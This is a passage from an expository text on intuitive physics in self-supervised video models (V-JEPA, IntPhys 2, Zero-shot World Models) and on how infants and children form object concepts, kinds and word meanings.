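In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested V-JEPA on pairs of possible and impossible videos from three benchmarks. They used the same scoring as for ADEPT, so guessing gives 50%. V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, which has simple computer-generated scenes, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and two language models that accept video did little better than untrained networks.

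The table shows results by property for a smaller V-JEPA, averaged over five training runs, and for 20 untrained networks. Untrained networks can exceed 50% because some benchmarks have biases that simple visual statistics pick up.

| Benchmark and property | V-JEPA (%) | Untrained networks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IntPhys, object permanence | 85.7 | 51.4 |
| IntPhys, continuity | 86.3 | 51.2 |
| IntPhys, constant shape | 83.7 | 51.7 |
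| GRASP, object permanence | 70.7 | 54.1 |
| GRASP, continuity | 65.0 | 55.0 |
| GRASP, support | 98.1 | 58.4 |
| GRASP, gravity | 74.9 | 55.3 |
| InfLevel, object permanence | 72.1 | 52.5 |

V-JEPA showed no reliable gain for solidity or collisions. Garrido and colleagues suspect this was partly because the frame rate was low and objects don't interact often enough in the training videos. Even so, the pattern differs from Spelke's account of infants, in which continuity and solidity follow from a single notion of a body. A network that has learned continuity without solidity probably lacks that notion.

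Hiding random pixels instead of large blocks during training lowered V-JEPA's IntPhys score by only about five points. The kind of footage mattered more. Tutorial videos worked best, while short clips of people handling things left the model almost at chance. With 128 hours of tutorials, V-JEPA still scored above 70% on every property Garrido and colleagues considered in that comparison. They conclude that a system can acquire intuitive physics without hardwired core knowledge.

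That conclusion is about what a machine can learn, and is weaker evidence about how infants learn. In the 128-hour experiment, the model processed the equivalent of 30 years of video, so it went through each hour about 2,000 times. Garrido and colleagues also chose the number of context frames that gave each model its best score on each property, so the scores show what a model can do under favourable conditions.

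High scores may also partly reflect sensitivity to unusual motion, since an object that jumps across the picture both violates continuity and moves in an unusual way. *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models* (Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod, 2026) tested this by flipping videos upside down or left to right, or playing them backwards. These changes preserve the statistics of motion, but a ball that falls upwards is physically implausible, whereas a mirror image of a normal fall is not. On GRASP, V-JEPA responded as a model of gravity and inertia should, showing surprise at upside-down and reversed videos but not at mirror images. On IntPhys, where it had its highest score of 98%, it showed surprise only at mirror images. That score is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that V-JEPA expects objects to persist.

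### IntPhys 2

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with 1,416 videos of realistic scenes, many filmed by a moving virtual camera. It covers permanence, continuity, solidity and immutability (objects keep their shape and structure). In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path and should change course only if there is a brick in the way. As in PLATO's tests, swapping the endings of two possible videos produces two impossible ones.

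Three people rated each video, and the majority rating counted. The table shows the percentage correct on the main set and on a held-out set whose answers Bordes and colleagues did not release.

| Model | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 96.4 | 92.4 |
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Cosmos-4B (predicts compressed video) | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
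| VideoMAEv2 (predicts pixels) | 59.4 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |

Limited memory may explain part of the drop. The videos last about ten seconds and hide objects for longer than earlier benchmarks did, while V-JEPA typically processes three or four seconds at a time. A model that has lost the relevant frames cannot use them to predict what should happen next. But people need only ordinary short-term memory to score well on IntPhys 2, so a memory failure would be a real limitation of the model, not a sign that the test is unfair.

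All of these benchmarks are purely visual. *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (2026) introduces pairs of videos in which a violation can be detected only by combining sight and sound. Infants can apparently use touch as well as vision to decide what is connected, so a test that uses only one sense may miss part of what an object concept does.

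### Whether footage from children helps

Replacing internet videos with video of what children see may not make models do better. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, trained a V-JEPA model on SAYCam, 472 hours of video from cameras worn by three children when they were 6 to 32 months old. It scored 0.50 on IntPhys 2, which is chance. V-JEPA 2, trained on over 1.7 million hours of video, scored 0.52 in the same evaluation. A pixel-predicting model trained on SAYCam scored 0.53, and a V-JEPA model trained on 128 hours of tutorials scored 0.54.

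Su and colleagues conclude that changing the amount and kind of video may not be enough. They suggest adding the child's own movements and actions, since children may learn physics by relating what they do to what they see. They acknowledge that SAYCam contains far less than a child sees. The benchmark also can't show which footage models learn more from, because it is too hard for all of them and all four scores are close to chance.

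### What the surprise responds to

The total error for a whole video can mislead, as it could with PLATO. For example, suppose a frame is divided into 100 patches and a ball vanishes from two of them, making the error in each 0.5 higher than in the possible video. In each of the other 98, some unrelated difference makes the error 0.02 lower. The total change is 1.00 − 1.96 = −0.96, so the impossible video is scored as less surprising, even though the model responded correctly where the ball vanished. With different numbers, an unrelated difference could just as easily produce the right answer.

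Xu and Cai compared such totals with the error at the violation. They trained a V-JEPA model on BabyView, an 868-hour collection of videos from cameras worn by young children. Early in training, they tested it on 150 pairs of PLATO's test videos. Both measures were right on 47 pairs and wrong on 60. Only the error at the violation was right on 24, and only the total was right on 19, so the measures disagreed on 28.7% of pairs.

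Xu and Cai also compared other V-JEPA models. On continuity, the score of the child-trained SAYCam model fell from about 80% to 54% when they counted only the error at the violation, so much of its apparent success came from errors elsewhere in the video. The score of a larger model trained on internet videos rose from about 68% to 73%. The child-trained BabyView model responded more strongly to the violation as training continued, but its final scores were still close to chance on PLATO's videos and only in the mid-50s on IntPhys.

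A model may make a larger prediction error on an impossible event for some reason other than its impossibility. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, rendered a sphere falling towards either a solid platform or an opening, then either stopping at the platform's height or continuing to fall. Stopping is possible only on the platform, and continuing to fall is possible only through the opening. Across 256 arrangements, V-JEPA 2 had a higher average error when the sphere stopped, whether or not there was a platform to stop it. The errors over the opening therefore suggested that the model understood support, and those on the platform that it misunderstood solidity, but the model had only predicted stopping less accurately than falling.

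A practical detector would need an error threshold above which it classifies an event as impossible. Hristov and colleagues set one on separate scenes and applied it to these. It was correct 80.7% of the time over the opening and 27.1% on the platform, and it wrongly flagged about 69% of the physically possible videos as impossible. Other irrelevant changes affected the error too. In another set of videos, repeating one frame often raised it, while darkening the whole clip lowered it.

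Instead of measuring a model's surprise, researchers can train a simple classifier, called a *probe*, on its features. In Hristov and colleagues' tests on IntPhys 2, a probe on V-JEPA 2 distinguished possible from impossible videos 57.9% of the time, where chance is 50%. Another probe was 97.7% accurate at identifying which of four visual treatments a video had received. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports probe results between about 55% and 68% on IntPhys 2 for several models, including ones that generate video. These models carry some information about whether an event is possible, but it is hard to extract and their surprise may not reflect it.

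### What is left of a hidden ball

In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) looked for a hidden object directly in V-JEPA 2's predictions. They made pairs of simple videos that were identical except inside a hidden region, where a ball either kept moving or ceased to exist. The model received the visible part and predicted features for the hidden part. They then checked which of the two versions the prediction was closer to.

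Immediately after the moving ball disappeared from view, one version of V-JEPA 2 made predictions closer to the outcome with the ball than to the one without it in 92% of 60 scenes. About a quarter of a second later, this was true in none of them. If the ball had stopped before it was hidden, the predictions were closer to the outcome with the ball in an average of 41% of scenes from half a second onwards. Copying the last visible features would have given 97–98%. A smaller and a larger version also stopped predicting the moving ball almost at once.

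The model sometimes still had information about the ball that it did not use to predict where the ball would be. In another test, a box closed over the ball and moved away. For the next 3.5 seconds, a probe could detect from the encoder's features for the box whether it contained a ball, with at least 91% accuracy. Yet the predictor's output matched an empty box in 95% of scenes when the box opened after half a second, and in all scenes when it opened after two seconds. A probe trained on the encoder's features of the revealed ball also almost never detected a ball in that output. The encoder had access to the earlier frames when it processed the box, so this information was not a memory that lasted beyond the clip.

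A weak trace of the ball remained in the prediction, so calling it "lost" is slightly too strong. The test also left most of the picture visible, whereas V-JEPA's training hides about 90% of it. When Xie and Alanwar hid that much, the 92% version kept the moving ball in its prediction for 1.1 seconds, but the other two did not improve. They suggest that when visible background surrounds a gap, the predictor fills it using the areas around it instead of earlier frames. Consistent with this, showing the ball again at the end of the clip hardly changed what the model predicted for the gap in between.

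More training could change this. After 16,000 further steps on ordinary videos with the usual masking, the smallest version predicted a moving ball's continued motion for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds. Prediction alone can therefore produce some expectation of continued motion, depending on the footage and training details. Separate training for 3,000 steps on artificial scenes of balls in boxes raised the response to a ball in a moving box from 5% or less to 100%, with no false response to boxes that had never held a ball.

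After the second kind of training, the model made strong predictions that contrary evidence barely changed, as happened with the chicks from the teleporting world. Even when the end of a clip showed that the ball was gone, the model's predictions for the earlier, hidden part still favoured the ball for more than a second.

The same training raised the 92% version's IntPhys score from 84.2% to 93.3%, but much of that gain must have come from something other than object permanence, such as getting used to artificial scenes. Training without the scenes that taught containment gave 94.3%. Training on objects redrawn at random places in every frame still gave 88.7%, although nothing in those videos except the background persisted from one frame to the next. None of these results came from filmed events with real hidden objects, so they show a gap between tracking and permanence only in how these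 models handle simple scenes.

### Finding an object by moving a patch

The Zero-shot World Model uses a different method to extract objects from a predictor. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a network on pairs of video frames between 0.15 and 0.45 seconds apart. Each frame is 256 pixels square and divided into 1,024 patches of 8 by 8 pixels. The network receives all of the first frame but only a random 10% of the second, about 102 patches, and predicts the rest.

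Because of this imbalance, the network learns what everything looks like from the first frame and how things, and the camera, have moved from the few patches of the second. If one patch shows part of a cup's handle 20 pixels further right, the network can predict the second frame well by moving the whole cup. Aw and colleagues found that revealing 10% of the patches removed about 90% of the prediction error, so most of the missing information was about a small number of movements.

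After training, they get information out of the network, which they call Ψ, in three steps:

- **Perturb:** make a small change to the input x, giving x_δ.
- **Compare:** measure the difference between the predictions Ψ(x) and Ψ(x_δ).
- **Aggregate:** summarise the difference as an answer.

To find a cup on a table, researchers place a patch from the cup in a new position, as if it had moved 20 pixels, and have the network predict a second frame. They then measure how far each part of the picture has moved compared with the prediction made without the change. If the cup has moved 20 pixels, the table none and some blurred pixels around the cup 3, a threshold of 10 pixels picks out the cup. The method is called "zero-shot" because nobody gives the network labelled examples of the task.

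The cup never has to move in the actual video. The network has learned how similar things move, so it can separate a stationary cup from the table, which Spelke's principles alone cannot do. The method is still close to cohesion, because it defines an object as whatever moves together, a definition the researchers chose when they designed the read-out. Under that definition, the object would include a shadow if the network moved the shadow with the cup.

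Aw and colleagues combine these steps into longer procedures. They find each point's depth from how it shifts between views from two eyes, and the boundaries of objects from how points shift after an imagined push. BabyZWM, a version trained only on BabyView's 868 hours of video, recorded by 34 children aged about five months to five years, was over 90% accurate at judging which of two points was further away. On SpelkeBench, a test of finding distinct, bounded objects regardless of kind, it rivalled some systems trained on outlines drawn by people, but fell slightly short of the best one.

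A stricter experiment used 132 hours of video from one child aged 9 to 30 months, and the resulting model did about as well on most tasks. It also did well when trained on each clip only once, in order of the child's age except for shuffling within periods of up to a day. This matters for comparisons with infants, because a child sees each moment only once. V-JEPA's 128-hour result used a similar amount of distinct video but depended on very many repetitions.

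The physics test showed hands interacting with one or two objects. It covered cohesion, support when either the upper or lower object moves, and whether a push passes from one object to another or separates them. The network received the first frame and a few patches of the second, including the hand's new position. To pass, a prediction only had to be closer to the true second frame than to the first. BabyZWM and the standard V-JEPA 2 scored close to 100% in almost every category, but a V-JEPA 2 trained on BabyView did not.

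Aw and colleagues acknowledge that this benchmark does not test object permanence. The network receives two frames less than half a second apart and has no memory of anything earlier, so it has no information about a ball that was already behind the sofa in the first frame. It also makes a single prediction when several futures are possible, which blurs the result.

Both the training and the read-out contributed to the results. Hiding equal proportions of the two frames made the model worse, even when Aw and colleagues kept the total amount of information the same. Replacing the imagined pushes with a search for matching features also lowered performance on every task they compared. An earlier version, described in *Learning visual cognition from children's visual experiences* (Aw, Lee and colleagues, 2025), relied on two components trained beforehand, so its success did not come from children's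 videos alone.

Aw and colleagues call their position *architectural nativism*, meaning that the network's structure, learning rule and read-outs are innate, while its knowledge of how things look and move comes from experience. Their result is a good argument against the claim that children's experience is too poor for them to learn to find objects from it, but a weaker one against core knowledge as a whole, partly because the read-outs already specify what to look for and the network does not represent hidden objects as continuing to exist. Much of the footage also comes from children older than the infants in the rod-and-block study.

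The model might be compared with children by the order in which its abilities appeared. Performance on depth reached 80% of its eventual improvement after 4.6% of training, on the physics test after 8.7%, and on finding whole objects after 69.8%. Aw and colleagues caution that the tests differ in difficulty. But if the order holds up, the network can predict what a pushed object will do long before the read-out can reliably find the object's boundaries.

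### Training on hidden and solid objects

Some models generate video, so researchers can have them complete an event. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark called WROP (World Reasoning with Object Permanence), built from 150 scene generators. Ninety of the generators concern object permanence, with scenes such as a ball rolling through a tunnel or three cups on a turntable. The other 60 concern solidity, with scenes such as a ball reaching a hole too small for it. Each generator produces 10,000 variations with different colours, lighting and arrangements, giving 1.5 million training examples. A separate test has two questions from each generator.

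In the exam, a model receives the first half of a clip, usually 2.5 seconds, with a written description, and generates what happens next. Zhang and colleagues tested 14 models. Twenty people compared the results in pairs without knowing which model had made them, and their 361 judgements produced Elo ratings (the system used to rank chess players) with an average of 1,500. The table shows the top four and the other models that continue a clip from its last frame. Models marked "regenerates" create the scene from scratch, using the clip as a guide.

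| Model | Use of the clip | Rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 3.0 Prime | Regenerates | 1,724 | 1,629–1,865 |
| MiniMax H3 | Regenerates | 1,724 | 1,645–1,838 |
| PWM-WROP | Continues | 1,680 | 1,604–1,782 |
| Seedance 2.5 | Regenerates | 1,650 | 1,554–1,752 |
| Grok Imagine | Continues | 1,457 | 1,363–1,555 |
| LTX-2.3 Extend | Continues | 1,453 | 1,364–1,546 |
| MAGI-1 24B | Continues | 1,248 | 1,137–1,316 |

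PWM-WROP is the only one of these models trained on WROP's examples. Zhang and colleagues took Cosmos3-Nano, an existing 16-billion-parameter model, and trained it further on those examples. PWM-WROP's lead of about 222 points over Grok Imagine implies that raters would prefer PWM-WROP's video about 78% of the time.

PWM-WROP's advantage was greatest for hidden objects. It ranked first when a moving screen covered a stationary group of objects, and third for both moving objects and objects in containers. For solidity, it ranked second when an object lost its support, fifth at barriers and eighth in collisions. In the turntable scene, a cup with a ball under it moves from the front to the back. PWM-WROP correctly showed the back cup being lifted, while Seedance 2.5 showed the front cup being lifted with a ball under it. In the barrier scene, PWM-WROP showed a ball stopping at a hole half its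 width, whereas several leading models showed it passing through.

The study does not show how much of this came from fine-tuning, because the 14 models did not include Cosmos3-Nano for a before-and-after comparison. Zhang and colleagues note that differences in architecture could explain some of the gap. The exam scenes also came from the generators that supplied the training material, which gave PWM-WROP an advantage over the others. A cup scene from a new generator would be a better test of whether PWM-WROP had learned about containers in general. Raters also judged object permanence together with natural motion and agreement with the description, so a high rating does not measure any one of them alone.

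### From prediction to reference

A network can contain readable information about an object without having a separable variable for that object. In Xie and Alanwar's test, the contents of a box could be read from the network's features, but the predictor made little use of those features. A stronger test would change the part of the network's state that seems to represent one ball and check whether only that ball's predicted path changes. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) suggests looking in the middle layers of V-JEPA 2's encoder, because the predictor detected impossible events better with features from those layers than with features from the last layers. One hypothesis is that the middle layers tie each velocity most closely to the object that has it.

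The Zero-shot World Model comes closer to passing such a test, since moving one patch moves the cup and leaves the table alone. But the change is to the network's input, and the answer is a set of pixels in one pair of frames. Nothing in the model connects those pixels with the ones it would pick out for the same cup a minute later, so it can separate objects without having anything like an object index. PWM-WROP has to keep track of which cup holds the ball to lift the right one, but we cannot tell from the ratings whether it does this with one variable or with information spread over the whole picture.

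None of these tests establishes that a model's representations refer to real objects. V-JEPA, like ADEPT, would respond to a perfect recording of a cup as it does to the cup. Training on footage from a moving child can lead a model to separate an object's motion from the camera's, and so to represent a scene with depth, but the model would still not distinguish the cup from a perfect recording of it.

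Actions could provide evidence that watching does not. A hand that reaches for a cup on a screen meets glass, so a model that predicted the results of reaching could predict better by representing the screen and the cup differently. V-JEPA makes predictions only from watching, and the Zero-shot World Model simulates pushes by editing a picture. Hristov and colleagues tested three models that take actions as input. Giving them the wrong action raised their prediction error, so the models were using the actions. Changing the colours also raised the error, even though every object in the simulation was in the same place.

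## How object concepts combine into kinds, words and theories

An infant or a network can follow a cup across a table without having the concept of a cup. Someone with that concept can recognise cups they have never seen, tell cups from bowls, and think about a cup that is in another room. Even if infants begin with a general notion of an object, psychologists still have to explain how children come to sort objects into kinds, learn words for them and form theories about them.

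### Combining concepts under rules

*Composition* means making new concepts by combining old ones under rules. A person who knows ten adjectives and ten nouns can understand 100 phrases such as "brown cup", including many they have never heard, because the same rule applies to all of them. The meaning also depends on how the parts are arranged, so "the cup in the box" and "the box in the cup" describe different scenes.

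Core systems combine poorly by themselves. According to Spelke, they compete for attention, so an infant can represent the objects in a scene or their approximate number, but not both at once. The infant therefore could not think "three shoes". Margolis and Laurence note that some philosophers call a representation a concept only if a thinker can combine it freely with all their other concepts. Core representations fail that test, although they pass some other tests.

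Spelke proposes that natural language combines concepts from the core systems. Many animals share these systems but none has a human language, which would explain why only people form such a wide range of concepts. Language also narrows the search for useful concepts, because generations of speakers have shaped each language so that the words for them tend to be short and frequent, and children learn such words most easily.

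As evidence, Spelke cites deaf people who grew up without an established sign language and invented gestures to communicate with their families, and adults who use newly emerging sign languages. Some studies found that these adults had a limited grasp of exact numbers, spatial relationships or mental states. But they have often also missed much conversation and schooling, so a lack of words may not be the whole cause.

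### From a tracked body to a cup

When a cup and a shoe come out one at a time from behind the same screen, ten-month-olds don't seem to expect two objects. Dillon's *Divisive language* gives Spelke's explanation. The core system for objects registers a single moving body, while the system for forms registers two shapes, and infants rely on the object system. If they hear a different name for each thing, they may infer that the speaker wants to share two different experiences, and rely on the shapes instead. The word "cup" then links the representations of body and shape into one concept, a body with a certain form. Older infants already have this concept, so they don't need to hear the names.

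Xu (1998), in *The Role of Labeling in Acquiring Kind Concepts in Infancy*, tested how names affected 24 nine-month-olds. A ball and a toy duck came out in turn from behind a screen, six times each. Some infants heard "a ball" and "a duck", while others heard "a toy" for both. The screen was then removed to reveal either one object or two. Infants who had heard two names looked for 8.6 seconds at one object and 7.3 seconds at two. Those who had heard one name looked for 5.4 and 7.8 seconds, respectively. Hearing two names therefore seems to have led infants to expect two objects.

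This small study provides modest evidence, because the direct comparison between the two groups fell just short of statistical significance. Xu later reported that two different tones, sounds or emotional expressions did not help infants in the same way, so not just any pair of signals produces the effect. Xu suggests that infants may expect each new noun for an object to name a different sortal, such as "ball" or "duck".

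Infants start to understand words by six to nine months. Bergelson and Swingley (2015), in *Early word comprehension in infants*, showed 49 infants aged 6 to 16 months pairs of videos and named one of them. Even the six- to nine-month-olds looked at the named video more often than chance, and performance rose substantially at around 14 months. An infant could pass this test by linking the sound "cup" with a certain appearance.

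A harder test is to name something that isn't there. In *Sixteen-month-olds comprehend unanchored absent reference*, infants heard sentences containing a familiar word, such as "cup", while looking at a checkerboard. A cup and a shoe then appeared. Sixteen-month-olds reliably preferred to look at the cup, but 13-month-olds did not. The word had apparently brought a cup to mind for the older infants before they saw one. An object index cannot do this, because it needs an object to attach to.

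Infants can learn a new word while the object it names is hidden. Northwestern University's *By 15 months infants begin to learn new words for objects* (2025) describes a study of 134 infants, half aged 12 months and half 15 months. They heard familiar words such as "apple" and "banana" with matching pictures, then heard "kumquat" while its picture was hidden. When a kumquat and a whisk later appeared, only the 15-month-olds looked longer at the kumquat on hearing the new word. They must have used the familiar words to form some idea of what a kumquat was, though they may have understood only that it was something like an apple or a banana.

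### What "gavagai" could mean

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist visiting people whose language no outsider knows. A rabbit runs past and somebody says "gavagai". The word could mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "undetached rabbit parts" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Whenever a rabbit is in view, so are its parts and a stage of its life, so if the speaker says "gavagai" exactly when a rabbit is in view, all three meanings fit equally well. More observations of the same sort don't change the odds between these meanings, as with the two models of the camera room.

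A learner whose prior favours objects can choose among a word's possible meanings. Cohesion favours the whole rabbit over one ear, because the ear stays joined to the rest, and over the rabbit together with the grass, because the rabbit leaves the grass behind when it moves. Continuity favours a lasting animal over a series of stages. The learner never seriously considers the other meanings, though it hasn't refuted them, and it will usually be right if the speaker divides up the world in the same way.

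The object prior still doesn't settle whether "gavagai" means rabbits, animals in general or this particular rabbit, whose name might be Gavagai. To choose among these, the learner needs some idea of which differences matter to the kind and evidence of how other people use the word.

Quine also thought that children acquire the notion of an individual object by learning grammar, especially phrases such as "a cup", "another cup" and "some water". Until then, on his view, a child who says "cup" is responding to a portion of experience, much as an adult might say "water" on seeing a puddle or a full glass. If so, children could not use a prior about objects to learn their first words.

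### Blickets and stads

Soja, Carey and Spelke (1991), in *Ontological categories guide young children's inductions of word meaning*, tested Quine's view on two-year-olds. The experimenter showed a child an unfamiliar object, such as a T-shaped metal plumbing fixture, and said "This is my blicket." The child then had to pick the blicket from two options, a plastic T and three or four pieces of metal. On other trials, the experimenter gave a new name to a substance, such as a pile of hair gel or hand cream, and the child chose between a different substance in the same arrangement and the same substance in a different arrangement, such as several small piles instead of one large one.

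If a new word labels the most noticeable features, children should use the same features for objects and substances. But in the first experiment, the objects had more complex shapes than the piles, which could have made shape more noticeable for objects. The second experiment used plain objects, such as pyramids and half eggs, and arranged the substances in elaborate shapes. The table shows how often children in that experiment chose the item that matched in shape and number rather than material. The familiar trials used cups, peanut butter and modelling dough.

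| Age and type of word | Solid objects (%) | Substances (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years, familiar words | 85 | 19 |
| 2 years, new words | 89 | 32 |
| 2½ years, familiar words | 98 | 2 |
| 2½ years, new words | 91 | 16 |

Children applied a word for an object to another whole object of the same shape, and a word for a substance to more of the same stuff, however it was arranged. The two-year-olds' results closely matched those of the first experiment, so the complexity of the shapes made little difference.

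Grammar did not explain the results either. Half the children heard "a blicket" and "some stad", which indicate whether the word names an object or a substance, but they did no reliably better than those who heard "my blicket" and "my stad". Two-year-olds who used such grammar correctly in their own speech also did no better than those who didn't. This is strong evidence against Quine's claim that children learn the grammar before they can distinguish objects from substances. However, the children had already been learning words for a year or more, so evidence that they made this distinction before learning any words has to come from studies of infants.

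The familiar cup trials come close to Quine's puzzle. After seeing a blue plastic cup, children could choose a white foam cup or some pieces of cup, and they nearly always chose the foam cup, so they did not treat pieces of a cup as a cup. This does not rule out Quine's own alternative, because his rabbit parts were still attached to the rabbit. To rule that out, an experimenter would have to find out how many cups the child thinks there are.

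Children may also prefer whole objects even when no word is involved. Soja and colleagues let 12 other two-year-olds choose which item to play with, without naming anything, and they took the whole object 65% of the time. This is well below the 89% for new words, so the preference explains only part of the result. Psychologists call the tendency to take a new word as a name for a whole object the *whole-object assumption*. It weakens when the child already knows a name for the object. When Ellen Markman and Gwyn Wachtel asked three-year-olds whether a new word meant an object or one of its parts, they chose the part in 20% of trials with unfamiliar objects and 57% with familiar ones.

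Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones proposed a simpler rule, that children assume names for solid things refer to shape. Soja and colleagues responded with an experiment in which the alternative to the shape match was a single intact object of the same material, rather than broken pieces. Children aged two and a half then matched by shape only 73% of the time, and in an experiment by Landau and colleagues, two-year-olds were at chance. The broken pieces had apparently made the choice easy because they could not be one object. On this reading, two-year-olds know that "blicket" names a kind of whole object but are not yet good at working out what makes two objects the same kind.

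Shape does become a more reliable guide. In *Perception, ontology, and word meaning* (1992), Soja, Carey and Spelke accept evidence that by age three, children extend a new noun for an object by shape, and a new adjective by colour or texture. But shape never fully determines the kind. Frank Keil found that ten-year-olds and adults were certain that surgery could not turn an antelope into a giraffe, even if it made the antelope look exactly like one. They thought that whether an animal is a giraffe depends on how it came to be that way, which can't be discovered by looking at its shape or tracking its path.

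### Combination without words

People may be able to combine core representations without language. Krøjgaard, Sonne and Kingo object in *More than language is needed to represent and combine different core knowledge* (2024) that people also combine them when they remember an event, play chess or imagine an object turning. These activities don't seem to consist of words, even though people can describe them in words. Spelke replies that they depend on further mechanisms for memory, planning and simulation, which link core knowledge with perception and thought. Her reply is plausible, but in making it she concedes that language is only one of several ways to combine core knowledge.

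In Wilcox and Baillargeon's narrow-screen experiments, four-and-a-half-month-olds apparently used differences in appearance to infer that there were two objects. They must have combined some information about form with some information about bodies, long before they could have learned to do so from nouns. This is another difficulty for the view that names first make the combination possible, though names may make it easier or more durable.

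Substances raise a similar problem. *Substances as a core domain* (Hespos and Rips, 2024) describes five-month-olds who watched a glass tip back and forth, which showed whether its contents were liquid or solid. They then saw a straw lowered into a glass, where it either sank to the bottom or stopped at the surface. Infants looked longer when the contents had changed from liquid to solid or the reverse. Other infants of about the same age responded in the same way to sand, and were surprised when one pouring produced two piles or when two pourings at opposite ends of a tray produced one.

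In earlier experiments, infants failed to notice when one of two piles of sand disappeared from behind its screen. Rips and Hespos (2015) suggest that infants may know about substances but have trouble relating that knowledge to what they know about objects. They later proposed that knowledge of substances belongs to its own core system. If core systems cannot share information, it's hard to see how an infant would know that a straw goes through water but not through another solid. A toy's behaviour in a collision also depends on whether it is made of rubber or metal.

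Whichever system is responsible, five-month-olds seem to relate straws to liquids without words. The claim that only language can combine concepts therefore looks too strong. A weaker claim, that words direct people to particular combinations, has better support. Dillon and her colleague Yi Lin showed adults two points and two line segments that formed an open figure, and asked them to click where the next point would be. People continued the zigzag when the figure was described as a traveller's path and closed it into a parallelogram when it was described as the edge of an object, so a few words determined which geometry they applied to the same picture.

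### Learning the words before their meanings

Carey thinks that some concepts are too new for a child to assemble from existing ones. In her account of *bootstrapping*, a learner first acquires a structure of linked words with little or no meaning, then gradually gives it meaning. Her main example is counting:

- **The list.** A two-year-old can recite "one, two, three, four, five" and point to a toy with each word, but if asked for four toys, may hand over a random number of them.
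- **The first meanings.** Over many months, the child learns what "one" means, then "two", then "three". For sets this small, the child can match the word to a few object files held in memory.
- **The step.** The child notices that the next word on the list goes with one more object. Applied to the rest of the list, this gives meaning to "five" and "six", which are too many for the object files.

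Lance Rips, Jennifer Asmuth and Amber Bloomfield objected that the last step assumes what it should explain. The words up to "three" fit the ordinary numbers, but they also fit a system that starts again after ten, as the hours on a clock do after twelve. Choosing the ordinary numbers seems to require some idea that they go on without repeating. This is Quine's puzzle applied to number. Carey can reply that children have expectations about lists and sets, but those expectations would then explain part of what she attributes to the word list.

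In *Core Knowledge Language and Number* (2017), Spelke proposes instead that children build number concepts by combining the core sense of approximate quantity with representations of objects as members of kinds, and that they need a natural language to do it. The two accounts differ on whether all the ingredients of the new concept were present from the start, but on both, a child who could only track objects, about three at a time, would never acquire the concept of seven.

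Carey extends bootstrapping to scientific theories. A student may learn that force equals mass times acceleration before properly understanding any of the three terms. The equation links the terms, and the student gives them meaning by solving problems, doing experiments and giving up everyday ideas that don't fit. "Mass" cannot be a simple combination of "heavy" and "big", because it takes its meaning partly from the theory it belongs to.

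### Words from one child's video

A machine can learn some links between words and objects from a child's own experience. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues used 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. They paired still frames with transcripts of what people were saying. One network turned each frame into a list of numbers, and another did the same for each utterance. Training made the two lists more alike if the frame and utterance had occurred together, and less alike if they hadn't.

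In the test, the model received a word such as "ball" and had to choose the matching picture from four. It was right 61.6% of the time across 22 categories, compared with 25% for guessing. A version trained on randomly mismatched frames and utterances scored 26.7%, so the original model had learned from what the child saw and heard together. When tested with pictures of objects on plain backgrounds, most of them unlike anything in the video, the original model averaged about 35% over 64 words.

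The model had no built-in object principles or whole-object assumption, so it is good evidence that a learner can match many words to pictures without them. But its choice between a picture of a ball and one of a car doesn't show whether it has linked "ball" to the ball, its surface or the sort of scene in which balls occur. A test like Soja and colleagues', with a choice between a whole cup and pieces of one, would be more informative.

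Vong and Lake found in 2025 that the method also works with recordings from the other two SAYCam children and with automatic transcripts. Also in 2025, Alvin Tan and colleagues used an image-and-text model to estimate how often what infants hear matches what they see. Matches, such as hearing "look at the ball" with a ball in view, were fairly rare compared with those in the captioned pictures usually used to train such models. With fewer matches to learn from, a child has to do more, such as remember a ball that has rolled away. Vong and colleagues' model cannot do this because it processes each frame separately.

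### Whether language models lack core knowledge

Large language models learn in nearly the opposite order to children. They first acquire a large structure of linked words, as in the first stage of Carey's bootstrapping, and many are later trained on images. Luo, Li and Deng (2025), in *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child*, argue that this order explains why the models could solve hard problems but fail at easy ones, and why small changes to a question could make them fail. Children build complex abilities on core knowledge, and without it, they say, a model's complex abilities have no support.

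Luo and colleagues draw their evidence from tests based on developmental psychology. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, did nearly as well as people at understanding intentions, which children typically manage at six or seven. It did very badly at judging how a scene looks from another person's position, which some three-year-olds can do, and larger models did no better at this than smaller ones. Luo and colleagues consider three explanations: the models lack built-in systems for such knowledge, have the knowledge but cannot retrieve it, or are trained on simple and advanced material all at once. They conclude that none of these rules out models learning such knowledge, and propose training them on huge numbers of simulated psychology experiments.

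The tests show an odd mixture of strengths and weaknesses, but they don't show that one causes the other. To establish that, researchers would have to give a model the missing knowledge and see whether its other abilities became more robust. Judging another person's view is also a doubtful example of core knowledge, since it isn't one of the abilities Spelke uses to define her six systems.

Later results count against the general claim. By late 2026, language models had solved famous open problems in mathematics and often completed programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A model that made an uncorrected mistake in 1% of steps would complete 200 steps without one only 13% of the time, so these models must either make very few mistakes or catch most of them. Either they can do mathematics and programming without core knowledge, or they have acquired it and the deficit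 was temporary. In the second case, we still wouldn't know whether larger scale or deliberate training removed the deficit.

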